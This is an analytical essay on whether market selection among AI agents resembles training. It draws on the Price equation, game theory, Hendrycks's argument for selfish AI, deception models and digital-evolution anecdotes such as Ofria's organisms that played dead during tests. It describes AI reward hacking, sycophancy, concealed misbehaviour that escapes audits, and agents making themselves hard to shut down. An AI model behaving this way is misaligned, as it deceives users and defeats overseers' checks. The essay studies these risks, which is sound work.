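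Rad and colleagues added artificial grading errors while training a small language model to write Python, and its accuracy on new problems did start to fall when $J$ became negative. The sign of $J$ gives our covariance condition, because when every answer is either correct or wrong, the covariance between score and correctness is $J\,p(1-p)$.

But the analysis calculates $J$ using a single average acceptance rate for all wrong answers, and reward hacking often exploits a particular flaw. A grader could reject most wrong answers, and so have a positive $J$, while accepting one kind of cheating nearly every time. If honest attempts passed only half the time, that kind of cheating would still have higher fitness and could spread.

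Rad and colleagues also find that training can't amplify a behaviour whose initial probability is zero, just as selection can't act on a variant that doesn't exist. So training can't amplify a reward hack that the model never tries, however well it would score.

Frank makes the broadest case that selection and training are a single process. He uses the Price equation to derive a general formula for how a learning system's parameters or a population's average traits change: $\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$. The force $f$ pushes towards better performance, and $M$ rescales that push. In a population, $M$ reflects how much traits vary, so even a strong push has no effect on a trait that every individual shares. The bias $b$ covers changes from other causes, including the momentum that many training methods carry over from earlier steps, and $\xi$ is random noise. He shows that natural selection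 and many standard training methods are special cases of this formula.

Frank's formula is very general, but he presents it as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so it can't show whether a market of AI agents will behave like a training run. He also notes that fitness equals relative performance only if the performance function includes every force that affects each type's share of the population. A developer's score may include nearly all of these forces in training, but in a market, price, advertising, contracts and app store rules also affect which agents spread, and a benchmark captures none of them.

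Börgers and Sarin's result also has limits. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a guide to the connections between game theory and reinforcement learning, the match holds over a fixed, finite period as the learning steps become very small. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) shows what can happen with larger steps. In a simple game with two actions, the replicator dynamics always settle down, but learning processes that approach them when the steps are small can behave very differently, even chaotically, when the steps are larger.

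The central claim is still convincing. Training favours some behaviours over others by a process much like selection, so we can't use "selection" alone to name a danger that arises only after training ends. But not every case of selection resembles training on a fixed score.

### When nothing is being maximised

In the example of rule-breaking agents, each type had a constant growth rate. Selection then looks like optimisation, because the average growth rate keeps rising until only the fastest type is left. *The Price Equation Program* gives the general result, a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. If each type's fitness stays fixed, selection raises average fitness by an amount equal to the variance in fitness.

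Fitness often depends on who else is present. The hawk–dove game is the standard illustration. Two animals meet over a resource worth 2. Two doves share it, so each gets 1. A hawk that meets a dove takes all of it. Two hawks fight, and the loser suffers an injury worth −4. Each hawk has an even chance of winning, so its average payoff is $(2-4)/2 = -1$.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
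| Payoff to a hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Payoff to a dove | 0 | 1 |

In a population of doves, everyone gets 1. A single hawk would get 2, so hawks spread. When a share $p$ of the population are hawks, a hawk gets $2 - 3p$ on average and a dove gets $1 - p$. The population settles at $p = 1/2$, where these are equal. Everyone then gets 0.5 on average, half of what they got when all were doves.

The average payoff in this game is $1 - 2p^2$, so it falls whenever the share of hawks rises, even though that share rises because hawks are doing better than doves. If 10% of the population are hawks, and each type's share changes by a fraction equal to a tenth of its payoff advantage over the average, the share of hawks rises to 10.72%. In the Price equation, the shift towards hawks, which have the higher payoff, adds 0.0058 to the average payoff, but everyone now meets more hawks, which subtracts 0.0087.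 This loss appears in the transmission term, although no animal has changed its behaviour.

When agents compete for a limited resource, the success of a trick depends on how many others use it, unlike when a developer trains one system on a fixed test. Suppose several agents share a pool of computing power and some reserve far more than they need. This benefits them while most agents are restrained, but everyone's work may slow down as the practice spreads. Garrido-Merchán observes that the equilibrium share of hawks, the agents that fight over a resource, is the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury, so reducing that share requires changing the environment rather than the learning algorithm. This holds when the loss from injury is greater than the value of the prize. If the loss were smaller, hawks would always do better and would take over.

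In the hawk–dove game, the quantity $p - p^2$ rises until the population reaches equilibrium, so one could say that selection maximises it. But no animal receives that quantity or has any reason to care about it, and the payoff the animals do receive falls.

In other games, such as rock–paper–scissors, no quantity keeps rising under selection. Each strategy spreads when the one it beats is common. Garrido-Merchán simulates the replicator dynamics from 40% rock, 35% paper and 25% scissors. The shares move in a closed loop, and the average payoff stays at zero. The population eventually returns to where it started, so any quantity that rises along the way must also fall. Bacteria can go through a similar cycle. Strains that make a toxin and its antidote kill strains that make neither. Once the vulnerable strains are gone, bacteria that make only the antidote save energy and take over. With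 no toxin left, the antidote wastes energy too, and strains that make neither return.

If people buy AI agents partly to beat their rivals' agents, what succeeds this year may fail next year because it succeeded. A proxy for a fixed purpose is therefore the wrong model of such a contest, even if every buyer has a clear purpose. This is the best argument against describing selection as the pursuit of a hidden reward.

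Payoffs that depend on other agents don't neatly separate selection from training, because they also arise when a developer trains several agents against one another. Garrido-Merchán concludes that single-agent learning is an optimisation problem, while multi-agent learning is a dynamical system, whose changing state we have to follow over time. A flat line on a training chart may mean that the agents have stopped changing, or that they are repeating a cycle of changes. The developer still wrote the rules of the contest and can stop it.

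### Favoured traits and what agents want

If selection needn't maximise anything, it may not give agents a goal. Agents that survive by being copied may not want to be copied. AI safety researchers have debated a closely related question, using human evolution as the example.

The argument from evolution is that natural selection optimised humans for genetic fitness, the success of their genes in reaching later generations, yet humans invented contraception. Similarly, training could reward an AI for one thing for a long time and still produce a system that pursues something else as soon as it has new options.

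Critics reply that fitness was never the target. If a breeder who wants pale moths lets more of the pale ones reproduce, a gene for paleness might rise from 60% to 67.5% of the population in one generation. The gene's relative fitness would be 1.125, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimising for fitness rather than selecting for paleness. Fitness measures how strong that selection was. It is calculated the same way when birds do the selecting. Among the peppered moths of industrial England, selection favoured dark wings when soot blackened the towns, and pale wings again when the air became cleaner. "Selection for fitness" describes both periods without identifying which colour was favoured in either.

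On this view, evolution gave people a mixture of desires, including for sex, children, status and knowledge, and they still pursue that mixture. The number of children they want has always depended on their circumstances, so contraception is poor evidence that they have abandoned what selection shaped them to want.

Defenders of the argument can drop the word "target" and keep most of the worry. Selection favoured certain desires because of their consequences in one environment, but the same desires may have very different consequences in another. This matters most for abstract desires, such as curiosity or the fear of death, because they don't specify what to do. People worked out how to eradicate smallpox, although no ancestor had done anything like it.

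Defenders also point out that a man could have hundreds of children by donating sperm, with little effort, yet hardly any men try. Critics answer that there were no sperm banks when these desires evolved, so selection could not have favoured wanting to use them. Both sides can accept this explanation of what happened, but they disagree about whether it should reassure us about AI.

In a basic policy-gradient method, the agent acts, and training changes its parameters to make that action more or less likely. The reward determines the size of the change. In that sense, reward measures the strength of an update, as fitness measures the strength of selection. The formula doesn't require the trained agent to represent the reward, let alone want it. In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese,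 the mouse still went to the corner.

Sceptics of this parallel think it explains too little, because an agent that can plan might learn how its scores are produced and try to raise them, whatever the update formula. It wouldn't need to discover every trick by chance and have training reinforce it. This seems right, but whether a particular model works this way has to be established for that model. For example, when o3 copied an answer from METR's scoring software, it showed that it would use the shortcut, but not whether it wanted a high score or had acquired a habit of taking shortcuts.

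The same caution applies to selection among agents. In our example, the rule-breaking agents spread because they are cheap. They don't need to want to spread, or to know that they are spreading. Selection would favour a desire to be copied only if agents with that desire ended up with more copies than agents without it.

Competition also does not reliably eliminate agents that fail to optimise. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) considers populations in which some players inherit a rule for choosing the best reply to what the population did last time, and others inherit a fixed strategy. Under the replicator dynamics, the optimisers do not always drive out players whose fixed strategy is *dominated*, meaning that some alternative is better whatever the others do.

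A reward is a number that a program computes during training, so an agent may be able to tamper with it, for example by editing the file that holds the score. Fitness, by contrast, is a count of what persisted or spread. If an agent gets more copies of itself by deceiving a buyer or breaking into a computer, its fitness really has increased. In this sense, Dodgson and colleagues are right that survival can't be hacked. But this doesn't protect people, because harmful ways of getting copied count as much as helpful ones.

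### Persistence without copying

The Lewontin conditions include inheritance, but some AI agents might keep running while others get shut down. If no agent is copied, it isn't obvious that this counts as selection.

The Price equation allows survival to count towards fitness. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* defines an individual's fitness as its number of offspring after a period of time, including the individual itself if it survives. An agent that isn't copied in that period therefore has a fitness of 1 if it survives and 0 if it is shut down, before we divide by the average.

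Suppose half of 100 agents make themselves hard to replace, perhaps by storing a firm's records in a format that only they can read. If firms shut down 10% of these agents and 30% of the others, 45 hard-to-replace agents and 35 others remain. The hard-to-replace share has risen from 50% to 56%, so the selection term is positive even though no agent has reproduced.

Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, would still not call this Darwinian selection, a term they reserve for lineages that reproduce and pass on heritable variation. They discuss "selection for function", Wong and colleagues' 2023 idea that arrangements that hold together well, such as minerals, tend to accumulate even if they never reproduce. Thomas and colleagues accept this as a useful description of such patterns but deny that it is a new evolutionary process.

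If agents never reproduce or change, sorting can only remove some of those already present. In our example, it can at most leave a population made up entirely of awkward agents, each no more awkward than before. By contrast, copying with small variations can accumulate improvements and produce agents unlike any in the original population.

Some cases fall in between. In Thomas and colleagues' account, a system can keep improving without reproducing if new arrangements keep forming and the more durable ones last. But each new arrangement is built afresh, not inherited from an earlier one, so improvement comes more from repeated sorting than from accumulated traits. Many business deployments of AI agents may look like this. A firm combines a model, some tools and instructions, keeps the combination if it works, and later builds another from some of the same components. The model may belong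 to a clear lineage even if the deployment as a whole doesn't.

Thomas and colleagues also require several arrangements that exist at the same time and can be compared. A single agent that runs for years and rewrites its own instructions doesn't meet this requirement because its earlier and later states don't compete with each other. It may become harder to shut down, but that would be a change within one agent, which belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation.

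## Why would competition favour deception and resource acquisition?

Someone looking for reward hacking asks how a system could score well on a measure without doing what people wanted. This search can miss traits that help an agent persist but do not affect its score. For example, a firm would find it harder to replace agents that store its records in a format only they can read, but a test of accuracy would not detect this practice.

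Competition alone doesn't produce a trend towards deception and resource acquisition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist even where nothing can adapt. If two agents compete fiercely for a contract but nobody keeps or copies the winner afterwards, its traits don't spread.

### Four traits that could help an agent spread

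In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks lists several traits he expects to spread among AI agents and explains how each would help an agent stay in use. He doesn't assume that the agents want to spread.

The simplest way competition favours deception is by rewarding agents for appearing useful. Customers adopt agents that seem useful, and where they can't check the work, they can judge only by appearances. Hendrycks points out that people who reward a model for telling the truth can only reward what they believe to be true. A model that knows more than they do may therefore score better by repeating their mistakes. This encourages *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear. Developers looking for flawed metrics would find this problem, since approval is a proxy that flattery exploits. But flattery could keep spreading even after developers stopped training on approval,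 because customers might still prefer agents that flatter them.

Self-preservation is harder to detect from scores. Hendrycks compares an AI that is easy to deactivate with one that is tightly integrated into daily operations. People will deactivate the first more often, so the second is more likely to remain. An agent could become hard to remove by persuading its operator that an easy off switch makes it unreliable, or by making the operator's income depend on it. Pleading not to be turned off might also make some people hesitate, whether or not the agent feels anything.

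AI safety researchers more often explain self-preservation by *instrumental convergence*, the idea that an intelligent system will protect itself because it can't achieve its goal once it's switched off. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry objects that this explanation rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected, whereas natural selection is proven to produce selfish creatures. Instrumental convergence also requires an agent that plans, while selection could favour a program just because it is tedious to uninstall.

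But being easy to remove can also help an agent spread. Suppose firms run 100 easily removed agents and 100 entrenched ones. Over a year, they shut down 30 of the easily removed agents and 10 of the entrenched ones. They also start 50 new copies of the easily removed kind, because trying it carries little risk, but only 20 of the entrenched kind. The year ends with 120 easily removed agents and 110 entrenched ones. Hendrycks compares the removals but not the new copies.

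Influence and resources can help an agent spread because they help it do its job. An office agent that can use a firm's email, calendar and bank account will finish tasks that an agent with only the calendar has to hand back to a person. If firms keep whichever agent finishes more tasks, the average agent will have more access over time, even if no agent asks for it. The same applies to computing power and money. Hendrycks adds that an agent might use its influence to pressure people into adopting it. In the office example, the score firms use to choose agents is accurate, because agents with more access do finish more tasks. But firms also have more to lose if an agent with that access goes wrong.

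Hendrycks also expects agents with weaker *side-constraints*, the limits on how an agent may pursue its goal, to outperform agents with stronger ones. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything that an agent told never to break it can do, and it can also break the law when that would be profitable and go unnoticed. It may do so very rarely, but it gains each time. However, an agent that misjudges its chances of getting caught may cost its owner more in fines than it earns, and some customers would pay extra for an agent that reliably refuses to break the law.

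*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* divides the undesirable traits that selection might favour into dispositions and capabilities. Customers may want a capability without the disposition that makes it dangerous. For example, a sales agent that understands people's fears will probably sell more even if it is honest, but the same understanding would help a dishonest agent manipulate people.

### Looking safe and being safe

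Deception deserves more attention than the other traits because it weakens the checks that people would use against all of them. People choose agents by the behaviour they can see, so their choices put little selection pressure on behaviour that appears only when agents are unobserved.

Suppose a population of 1,000 agents contains 900 safe ones, 80 that misbehave openly and 20 that misbehave only outside tests. An audit removes nine in ten of the open offenders and no other agents, which leaves 8 open offenders and 20 concealed ones. The share of agents that misbehave falls from 10% to 3%, but concealed offenders now make up 71% of all offenders, up from 20%. If they also have the 5% advantage of the rule-breakers in the earlier example, they will match the safe agents in number after about 78 rounds, even if the same audit is repeated, because it doesn't detect them.

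These agents can deceive people without planning to. Hendrycks compares such systems to the Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Programmers wrote that software to cheat the tests, but the cars themselves had no intentions.

Biologists also recognise deception without intent. *Catch me if you can*, a study of dodging behaviour in wild mice, describes four levels of deception distinguished by the behavioural scientist Robert Mitchell. At the first level, organisms deceive all the time because of how they are built, like the beetle daisy, whose spots resemble female flies and attract males that pollinate it. At the second, they deceive by reflex, and at the third, they repeat a deceptive act because it has worked before. Animals intend to mislead only at the fourth level. A language model that sounds confident because people rewarded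 confident answers has learned a habit of the third kind, and selection could spread that habit as readily as deliberate lying.

Cooperation can make deception more advantageous. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, the zoologists McNally and Jackson (2013) modelled a population with three strategies. *Conditional cooperators* try to help only individuals who cooperate. *Honest defectors* never help and don't hide it. *Tactical deceivers* never help either, but they give up some fitness to conceal this.

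Helping lowers the helper's payoff by $c$ and raises the recipient's by $b$, while concealment lowers a deceiver's payoff by $d$. Cooperators mistakenly help a defector in a fraction $s$ of their interactions, and they fail to recognise a deceiver with probability $q$. They therefore help a deceiver with probability $q + s - qs$. In a population consisting almost entirely of cooperators, a cooperator earns $b - c$ per round, an honest defector earns $bs$, and a deceiver earns $b(q + s - qs) - d$.

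McNally and Jackson plot the model with $b = 1.5$, $c = 0.5$ and $s = 0.2$. If concealment costs 0.2, the payoffs are:

| Strategy, when nearly everyone else cooperates | Payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 1.00 |
| Honest defector | 0.30 |
| Deceiver who escapes recognition 50% of the time | 0.70 |
| Deceiver who escapes recognition 80% of the time | 1.06 |

Open cheating gives no advantage here, but deception does if deceivers escape recognition more than 75% of the time. But once everyone is a deceiver, nobody helps anybody, and an honest defector does better because it spends no effort on concealment. Cooperation then collapses and deception disappears.

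Deception persists only if it becomes less effective as it becomes more common, perhaps because cooperators learn to spot it. McNally and Jackson represent this by setting $q$ to the share of the population that isn't deceiving. With the payoffs above, the population then settles at about 68% cooperators and 32% deceivers. Everyone earns about 0.56, compared with 1.00 when all cooperate.

McNally and Jackson also looked for this link in 24 primate species. They scored each species from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. Observers had reported more tactical deception in species with higher scores, and this pattern held after McNally and Jackson allowed for brain structure and how much researchers had studied each species. They call this initial support rather than an authoritative test because most of the reports were anecdotes.

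In the same way, customers who reward AI agents for good behaviour also make that behaviour worth faking. *The evolution of deception* likewise treats deception, by natural or artificial agents, as a refusal to cooperate that looks like cooperation to its target. But the parallel with McNally and Jackson's model is loose, because its cheats and victims belong to one population and compete to reproduce, whereas customers don't compete with AI agents to be copied. Customers who lose money to a deceptive agent can also investigate, sue or change the test.

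*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) gives a more direct model. Each simulated AI model holds a set of "beliefs". Each belief has an *alignment signal*, which measures how good it looks on a test, and a *true value*, which measures how much good it does in the world. The correlation between the two is $\rho$. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but does harm. Models that score higher on the test tend to leave more copies, while true value has no direct effect on copying.

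Before selection begins, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{2\pi}.$$

This is 25% if the test is unrelated to true value, about 10% if $\rho = 0.8$, and zero if $\rho = 1$. In the simplest simulations, where copies are exact, selection with an uninformative test left about 35% of beliefs deceptive. Selection had favoured beliefs that looked good, whether they were harmful or beneficial, so more of the remaining harmful beliefs looked good, but average true value stayed close to zero. Average true value ended up higher as $\rho$ increased, reaching about 0.40 with a perfect test.

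So this version doesn't show the appearance of safety displacing actual safety. It agrees with the Price equation, which implies that selecting for apparent safety also increases actual safety as long as the two are positively correlated.

Eicher's later versions are less reassuring. They draw beliefs from a beneficial, a neutral and a deceptive cluster, and give the beneficial and deceptive clusters the same average alignment signal. Eicher then added mutation, which swaps some of a new model's inherited beliefs for others. Under strong selection, mutation raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96. True value didn't improve, and with mutation it was −0.058 under weak selection and −0.083 under strong selection. This is roughly what the selection argument predicts, though the fall is small and Eicher assumed from the start that harmful beliefs can look as good as beneficial ones.

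In one of Eicher's more alarming results, the deceptive cluster supplied only 10% of beliefs at the start, but 32% of beliefs were deceptive at the end. The real increase must be smaller, because some beliefs from the neutral cluster also look good and do harm, and these are counted in the 32% but not in the 10%.

Eicher also tried improving the tests. Steadily raising the correlation between the test and true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but also lowered test scores. Rewriting the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when done on its own. Combining both changes with mutation reduced deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points and raised true value, with no significant change in test scores. Eicher concludes that test scores improved too, but the results don't show this. Eicher also didn't test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear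 how much each contributed.

Hendrycks doubts that examining a system's internal beliefs would be enough to deal with deception, because selection could favour self-deception. A system that sincerely believed its harmful plan was safe would pass a perfect lie detector. Similarly, the biologist Robert Trivers has suggested that humans may mislead others more convincingly if they have first misled themselves. Still, people can check a plan's effects separately, because a sincere mistake doesn't hide them.

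### When more power stops helping

Hendrycks accepts that selection doesn't always favour acquiring more resources or power. An agent that hoards resources may spread less than one that uses them to make other agents, and an agent can spread its own information by sacrificing itself for similar ones. He notes that elephants evolve to be smaller and less powerful where there are no predators. He also thinks that an AI obsessed with making paperclips, a standard example in AI safety, would compete badly against systems without that obsession. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* concludes that an individual agent "will not necessarily shore up power".

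This makes his account more realistic but harder to test. An agent that resists replacement may be selfish in his sense, but an agent that accepts replacement by a newer version carrying much of the same information may be too. Customers who can upgrade easily may stay with one company's models for longer. Selection could then favour agents that accept replacement, because this would help their lineage last.

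Hendrycks makes a much stronger prediction about systems that can edit their own goals. He argues that some of them might come to value their own fitness directly, and that these would outcompete systems that spent effort on anything else. He calls this *fitness convergence*. Competition would then erode every other value, including beauty, pleasure and relationships.

The argument assumes that a system does best by aiming at fitness. Such a system must work out what will raise its fitness, which may be difficult in a changing market. Another system might do as well with a simple habit that happens to work. In the evolutionary models discussed earlier, optimisers don't always drive out players with fixed strategies, even poor ones. As long as customers still choose which systems to run, a system that valued its own spread above their interests would also have to hide this from them.

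### Why cooperation might not protect people

Selection can also produce cooperation. Vampire bats feed members of their group that failed to find blood that night, and worker ants look after young that aren't their own. Hendrycks reviews the main biological mechanisms behind such cooperation and argues that they would lead AI systems to cooperate with one another rather than with people.

*Direct reciprocity* works when the same individuals meet repeatedly. Suppose helping costs an agent $c$, the help it receives in return is worth $b$, and after each meeting there is a probability $w$ of another. An agent in a lasting partnership earns $(b - c)/(1 - w)$ on average. An agent that cheats earns $b$ once, after which its partner stops helping. Reciprocity therefore pays when

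$$w > \frac{c}{b}.$$

Hendrycks expects $b$ to shrink, because people will have less to offer AI systems as those systems become more capable. Once $b$ falls below $c$, reciprocity is a net loss for them, however often the two sides meet. He thinks AI systems' incentive to trade with people would weaken in the same way.

*Indirect reciprocity* works through reputation. Helping one individual benefits the helper if others hear about it and become more willing to help in return. Reputation would stop protecting people once AI systems had little to gain from being well regarded by them. It also rewards good behaviour mainly when somebody is watching. According to *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse*, animals with an audience may present themselves as more cooperative, more aggressive or more harassed than they are. Low-ranking chimpanzees,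 for example, exaggerate their distress calls if a listener outranks their attacker.

*Emotions and courtship help bonded pairs cooperate*, which models the evolution of pair bonds, reports that bonds relying on emotion rather than on keeping track of favours were highly vulnerable to deceit. Cooperation lasted only where deceit was infeasible or extremely disadvantageous to the deceiver. Hendrycks raises a similar worry that users may resist switching off charming AI companions even if the companions become dangerous.

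*Kin selection* favours helping relatives, because they are likely to carry the same heritable traits. It favours helping when $rb > c$, where $b$ is now the benefit to the recipient and $r$ is their relatedness, roughly how much more likely than chance they are to share the helper's traits. If several AI models compete, exact copies of one model have an $r$ close to 1, so they should help one another whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. People don't carry the model's traits, so their $r$ is about zero and kin selection would not favour helping them, however large the benefit.

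*Group selection* favours traits that help a group outcompete other groups, even if those traits disadvantage the individuals that have them. As long as groups of people and AI systems do better than groups of AI systems alone, it could favour AI systems that work well with people. Hendrycks expects this to end when people no longer add anything. Group selection can also make groups more hostile to outsiders. For example, chimpanzees often cooperate within their own troop but treat other troops viciously.

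He also would not rely on more intelligent systems becoming more moral. That would require moral truths that reason can discover, that are good for people, and that AI systems would act on. He has more hope for well-designed incentives, internal constraints and institutions.

These arguments work best for a world in which AI systems no longer need anything from people. For now, people largely decide which agents to keep and copy, and being kept and copied is the most valuable thing anyone could offer an agent under selection. This makes $b$ very large in the formula for direct reciprocity. Reciprocity with people would therefore fail only after they had lost much of their control, so its failure can't explain how they lose control. Hendrycks has to explain that loss with traits that would spread while customers are still choosing between agents.

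### If buyers punish harm

Customers have good reasons to avoid agents that harm them. Boudry and Friederich argue that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish traits, because people with foresight do the selecting. They compare AI with two other risky technologies, aviation and nuclear energy. An airline that neglects maintenance may save money for a while, but a crash can drive its passengers away. In a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry suggests that people could select AI systems for helpfulness and non-aggression, just as they bred dogs to be friendly and obedient.

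*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that AI systems will tend to be submissive or sycophantic, the opposite of selfish, because people select them for satisfying their users. Hendrycks also expects sycophancy, but he regards it as a way for an agent to spread at its user's expense. Which view is right in a given case depends on whether users can tell good service from flattery and whether they care about the difference.

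Competition can favour honesty if people discover deception often enough. Suppose deception adds a fraction $g$ to an agent's growth each round, people discover it with probability $p$, and discovery removes a fraction $L$ of the agent's copies. When these numbers are small, deception spreads only if $g$ is greater than about $pL$.

Copying can make the discovery of deception much more damaging. If each of 10,000 identical agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing its deception in a given month, about ten should do so in the first month. If customers then abandon the model altogether, all 10,000 copies disappear. A dishonest employee might go undetected for years, but a dishonest model with this many copies almost certainly won't. This is the best reason to expect honest models to succeed in a market for widely used agents.

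Punishment by buyers works only if customers learn about the deception, trace it to the model and object to it. A firm will probably replace an agent that cheats it, but may be satisfied with one that misleads competitors or hides pollution from a regulator. Such punishment therefore protects buyers better than it protects anyone else. It is also weaker against gradual dependence, because each year's decision to keep an agent may be sensible even if the firm would have rejected the eventual result.

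### Predictions that could fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that models of selection may be quicker and easier to test on AI systems than on living things. Some of the claims above are specific enough to test this way.

McNally and Jackson predict more deception where cooperation requires a greater sacrifice. If this carries over to AI agents, they should misreport their work more often on tasks that take more time or computing power to do properly, when the chance of being caught is the same. The difference should also grow over successive rounds of copying. If the difference is there from the start and doesn't grow, selection among agents is probably not the cause.

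Researchers could test whether competition favours self-preservation using records of which agents firms install and drop. If Hendrycks's argument is right, then among agents that perform equally well, those that are harder to remove should gain market share. But firms might instead favour agents they can easily drop. Under instrumental convergence, self-preservation comes from planning, so it should be stronger in systems that plan better, even among newly trained systems that no customer has chosen yet.

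The reply about buyers can also be tested. If it is right, deception that harms buyers should become rarer rather than keep spreading as they get better at detecting and punishing it. Deception that harms only outsiders should persist unless someone else penalises it.

Hendrycks's broader prediction that the most influential AI agents will be selfish is much harder to refute, because "selfish" covers so many traits. To test it, we would first have to say which traits we expect to spread in a particular market, and how quickly.

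## What have experiments with evolving programs and competing language models found?

Researchers have seen unexpected and sometimes unwelcome traits arise in evolving programs since the early 1980s. More recently, several groups have looked for similar changes in language models. Many of these experiments involve "competition", but in very different forms. In some, a researcher chose a scoring method and kept whatever scored well. In others, programs copied themselves until they ran out of room.

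| Experiment | Measure that drove the change | Overseer | How traits passed on | What grew or spread | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | A "Worth" score | Its programmer | New rules built by old ones | One rule's own score | Reward hacking |
| Tierra | None | Its builder, who set no task | Self-copying with errors | Parasites | Selection |
| Ofria's organisms | A test that removed fast copiers | The researcher | Self-copying with mutations | Speed hidden from the test | Both |
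| Harvard grid world | None | Its builders, who set no task | Mutated copies of a parent's network | Long foraging trips, killing | Selection |
| Models trained on audience choices | A simulated audience's preference | The researchers | Fine-tuning | Persuasive messages, some false | Reward hacking, if truth was part of the aim |
| Agents given easy problems | Points for answers, minus costs | The researchers | A record of past rounds | Working without a tool | Neither |
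| Agents that could collude | Capital | The researchers | Imitation | Collusion | Imitation, with no selection among agents |

### Eurisko and Tierra

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko to discover new concepts and new rules of thumb, which he called heuristics. Each one had a number called its Worth. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes how Lenat used the program to design fleets for a space-battle game. Weapons that proved valuable gained Worth, up to a maximum of 1,000. Eurisko changed its fleets at random at first, then turned the lessons of each victory into new heuristics. It also recorded the creator of each concept, which was always Lenat at first but increasingly a heuristic.

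One of the first heuristics Eurisko produced soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat examined it but could not see what it was doing so well. He eventually found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture. He also found this kind of trick hard to prevent.

This is a very simple case of reward hacking. Lenat had chosen Worth as a proxy for usefulness, and he could explain what was wrong as soon as he understood the trick. The heuristic's score rose, but the heuristic didn't multiply, so selection pressure adds little to the explanation.

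The biologist Tom Ray did not score the creatures in Tierra, a system he described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). They were short sequences of machine instructions that copied themselves. According to *Digital Darwinism* (1992), in the University of Delaware magazine Messenger, they lived in a block of memory that held 60,000 instructions. They competed for memory, which served as space, and for computer time, which served as energy.

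Parasites soon appeared. They had lost their own copying instructions and used a neighbour's, so they had less code to copy. *Evolving digital ecological network* calls this parasitism the first ecological interaction to evolve in artificial-life software. The parasites' success depended on how common their hosts were. Some later creatures could reproduce only in cooperative groups, and new cheats then invaded those groups.

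The parasites in Tierra had no proxy to exploit. They harmed their hosts, but Ray saw the lifelike evolution he wanted. Tierra therefore shows that free-riding can evolve when nobody rewards it, but it doesn't show that anything went wrong from a person's point of view.

Ray's colleagues worried that if his creatures reached a computer network, selection would favour those that were hardest to eradicate. Christopher Langton and Doyne Farmer suggested running them on a simulated computer instead of directly on a real one. This let Ray keep control of the machine, even though he set no measure of success for the creatures.

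He also expected evolving machine code to be capable of any level of complexity, because similar instruction sets can express any computation. But this implies only that very complex programs are possible, not that selection will ever reach them.

### Organisms that hid from a test

Charles Ofria, a researcher in digital evolution, had a stranger experience. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes it among 32 anecdotes from people who evolve programs.

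Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with a high rate of mutation. The programs could perform tasks that let them run faster and therefore copy themselves faster. This made it hard to tell whether a lineage was thriving because it withstood mutations well or because it had become faster, so he decided to stop the programs from getting any faster.

Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. The system deleted mutants that were faster than their parents and left the rest in the population.

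Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had used the same inputs in every test. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, which Lehman and colleagues compare to "playing dead" in front of a predator. In the main population, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

Ofria then randomised the test inputs so that they matched what organisms met in the main population. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. Some organisms now performed the speed-raising tasks only part of the time, so one that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test.

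The trick could spread despite the risk of deletion because each mutation was tested only once, while the extra speed lasted. Suppose 100 mutants use the trick and the test deletes 50. If ordinary organisms increase by 10% a round and the surviving mutants by 15%, the survivors' descendants will outnumber those of 100 ordinary organisms after about 16 rounds.

The method that finally worked tracked copying rates along each lineage and deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

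The term "reward hacking" fits this case well. Ofria was the overseer, speed in the test was his proxy, and his true objective was a population that didn't get faster. The proxy and the objective also meet Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable pair. A mutant that is slightly faster than its parent in the test fails, while a much faster one that halts during the test passes, even though it does more damage to the experiment. Lehman and colleagues group the anecdote with others about badly specified fitness functions.

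But the test only determined which mutants could stay, and passing it didn't give an organism any extra copies. An organism that played dead in the test but copied at the ordinary speed elsewhere would have gained nothing by playing dead. Playing dead spread because it protected faster copying, an advantage that Ofria had never chosen as a goal and was trying to remove.

In another of the anecdotes, Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then changed the score to how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Creatures with a heavy head on a long pole evolved to topple over and swing the foot of the pole into the air, which improved their scores nearly tenfold. So a new exploit may appear after a researcher fixes the score, even when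 that score is the only source of selection pressure.

Removing the measure would have different effects in the two cases. Towers and poles would have no advantage without Krcah's score. Playing dead would also lose its advantage without Ofria's test, but fast copying would spread more easily than before. The reward-hacking description identifies the flaw in the test, and the selection description explains why organisms kept appearing that could exploit whatever flaw remained.

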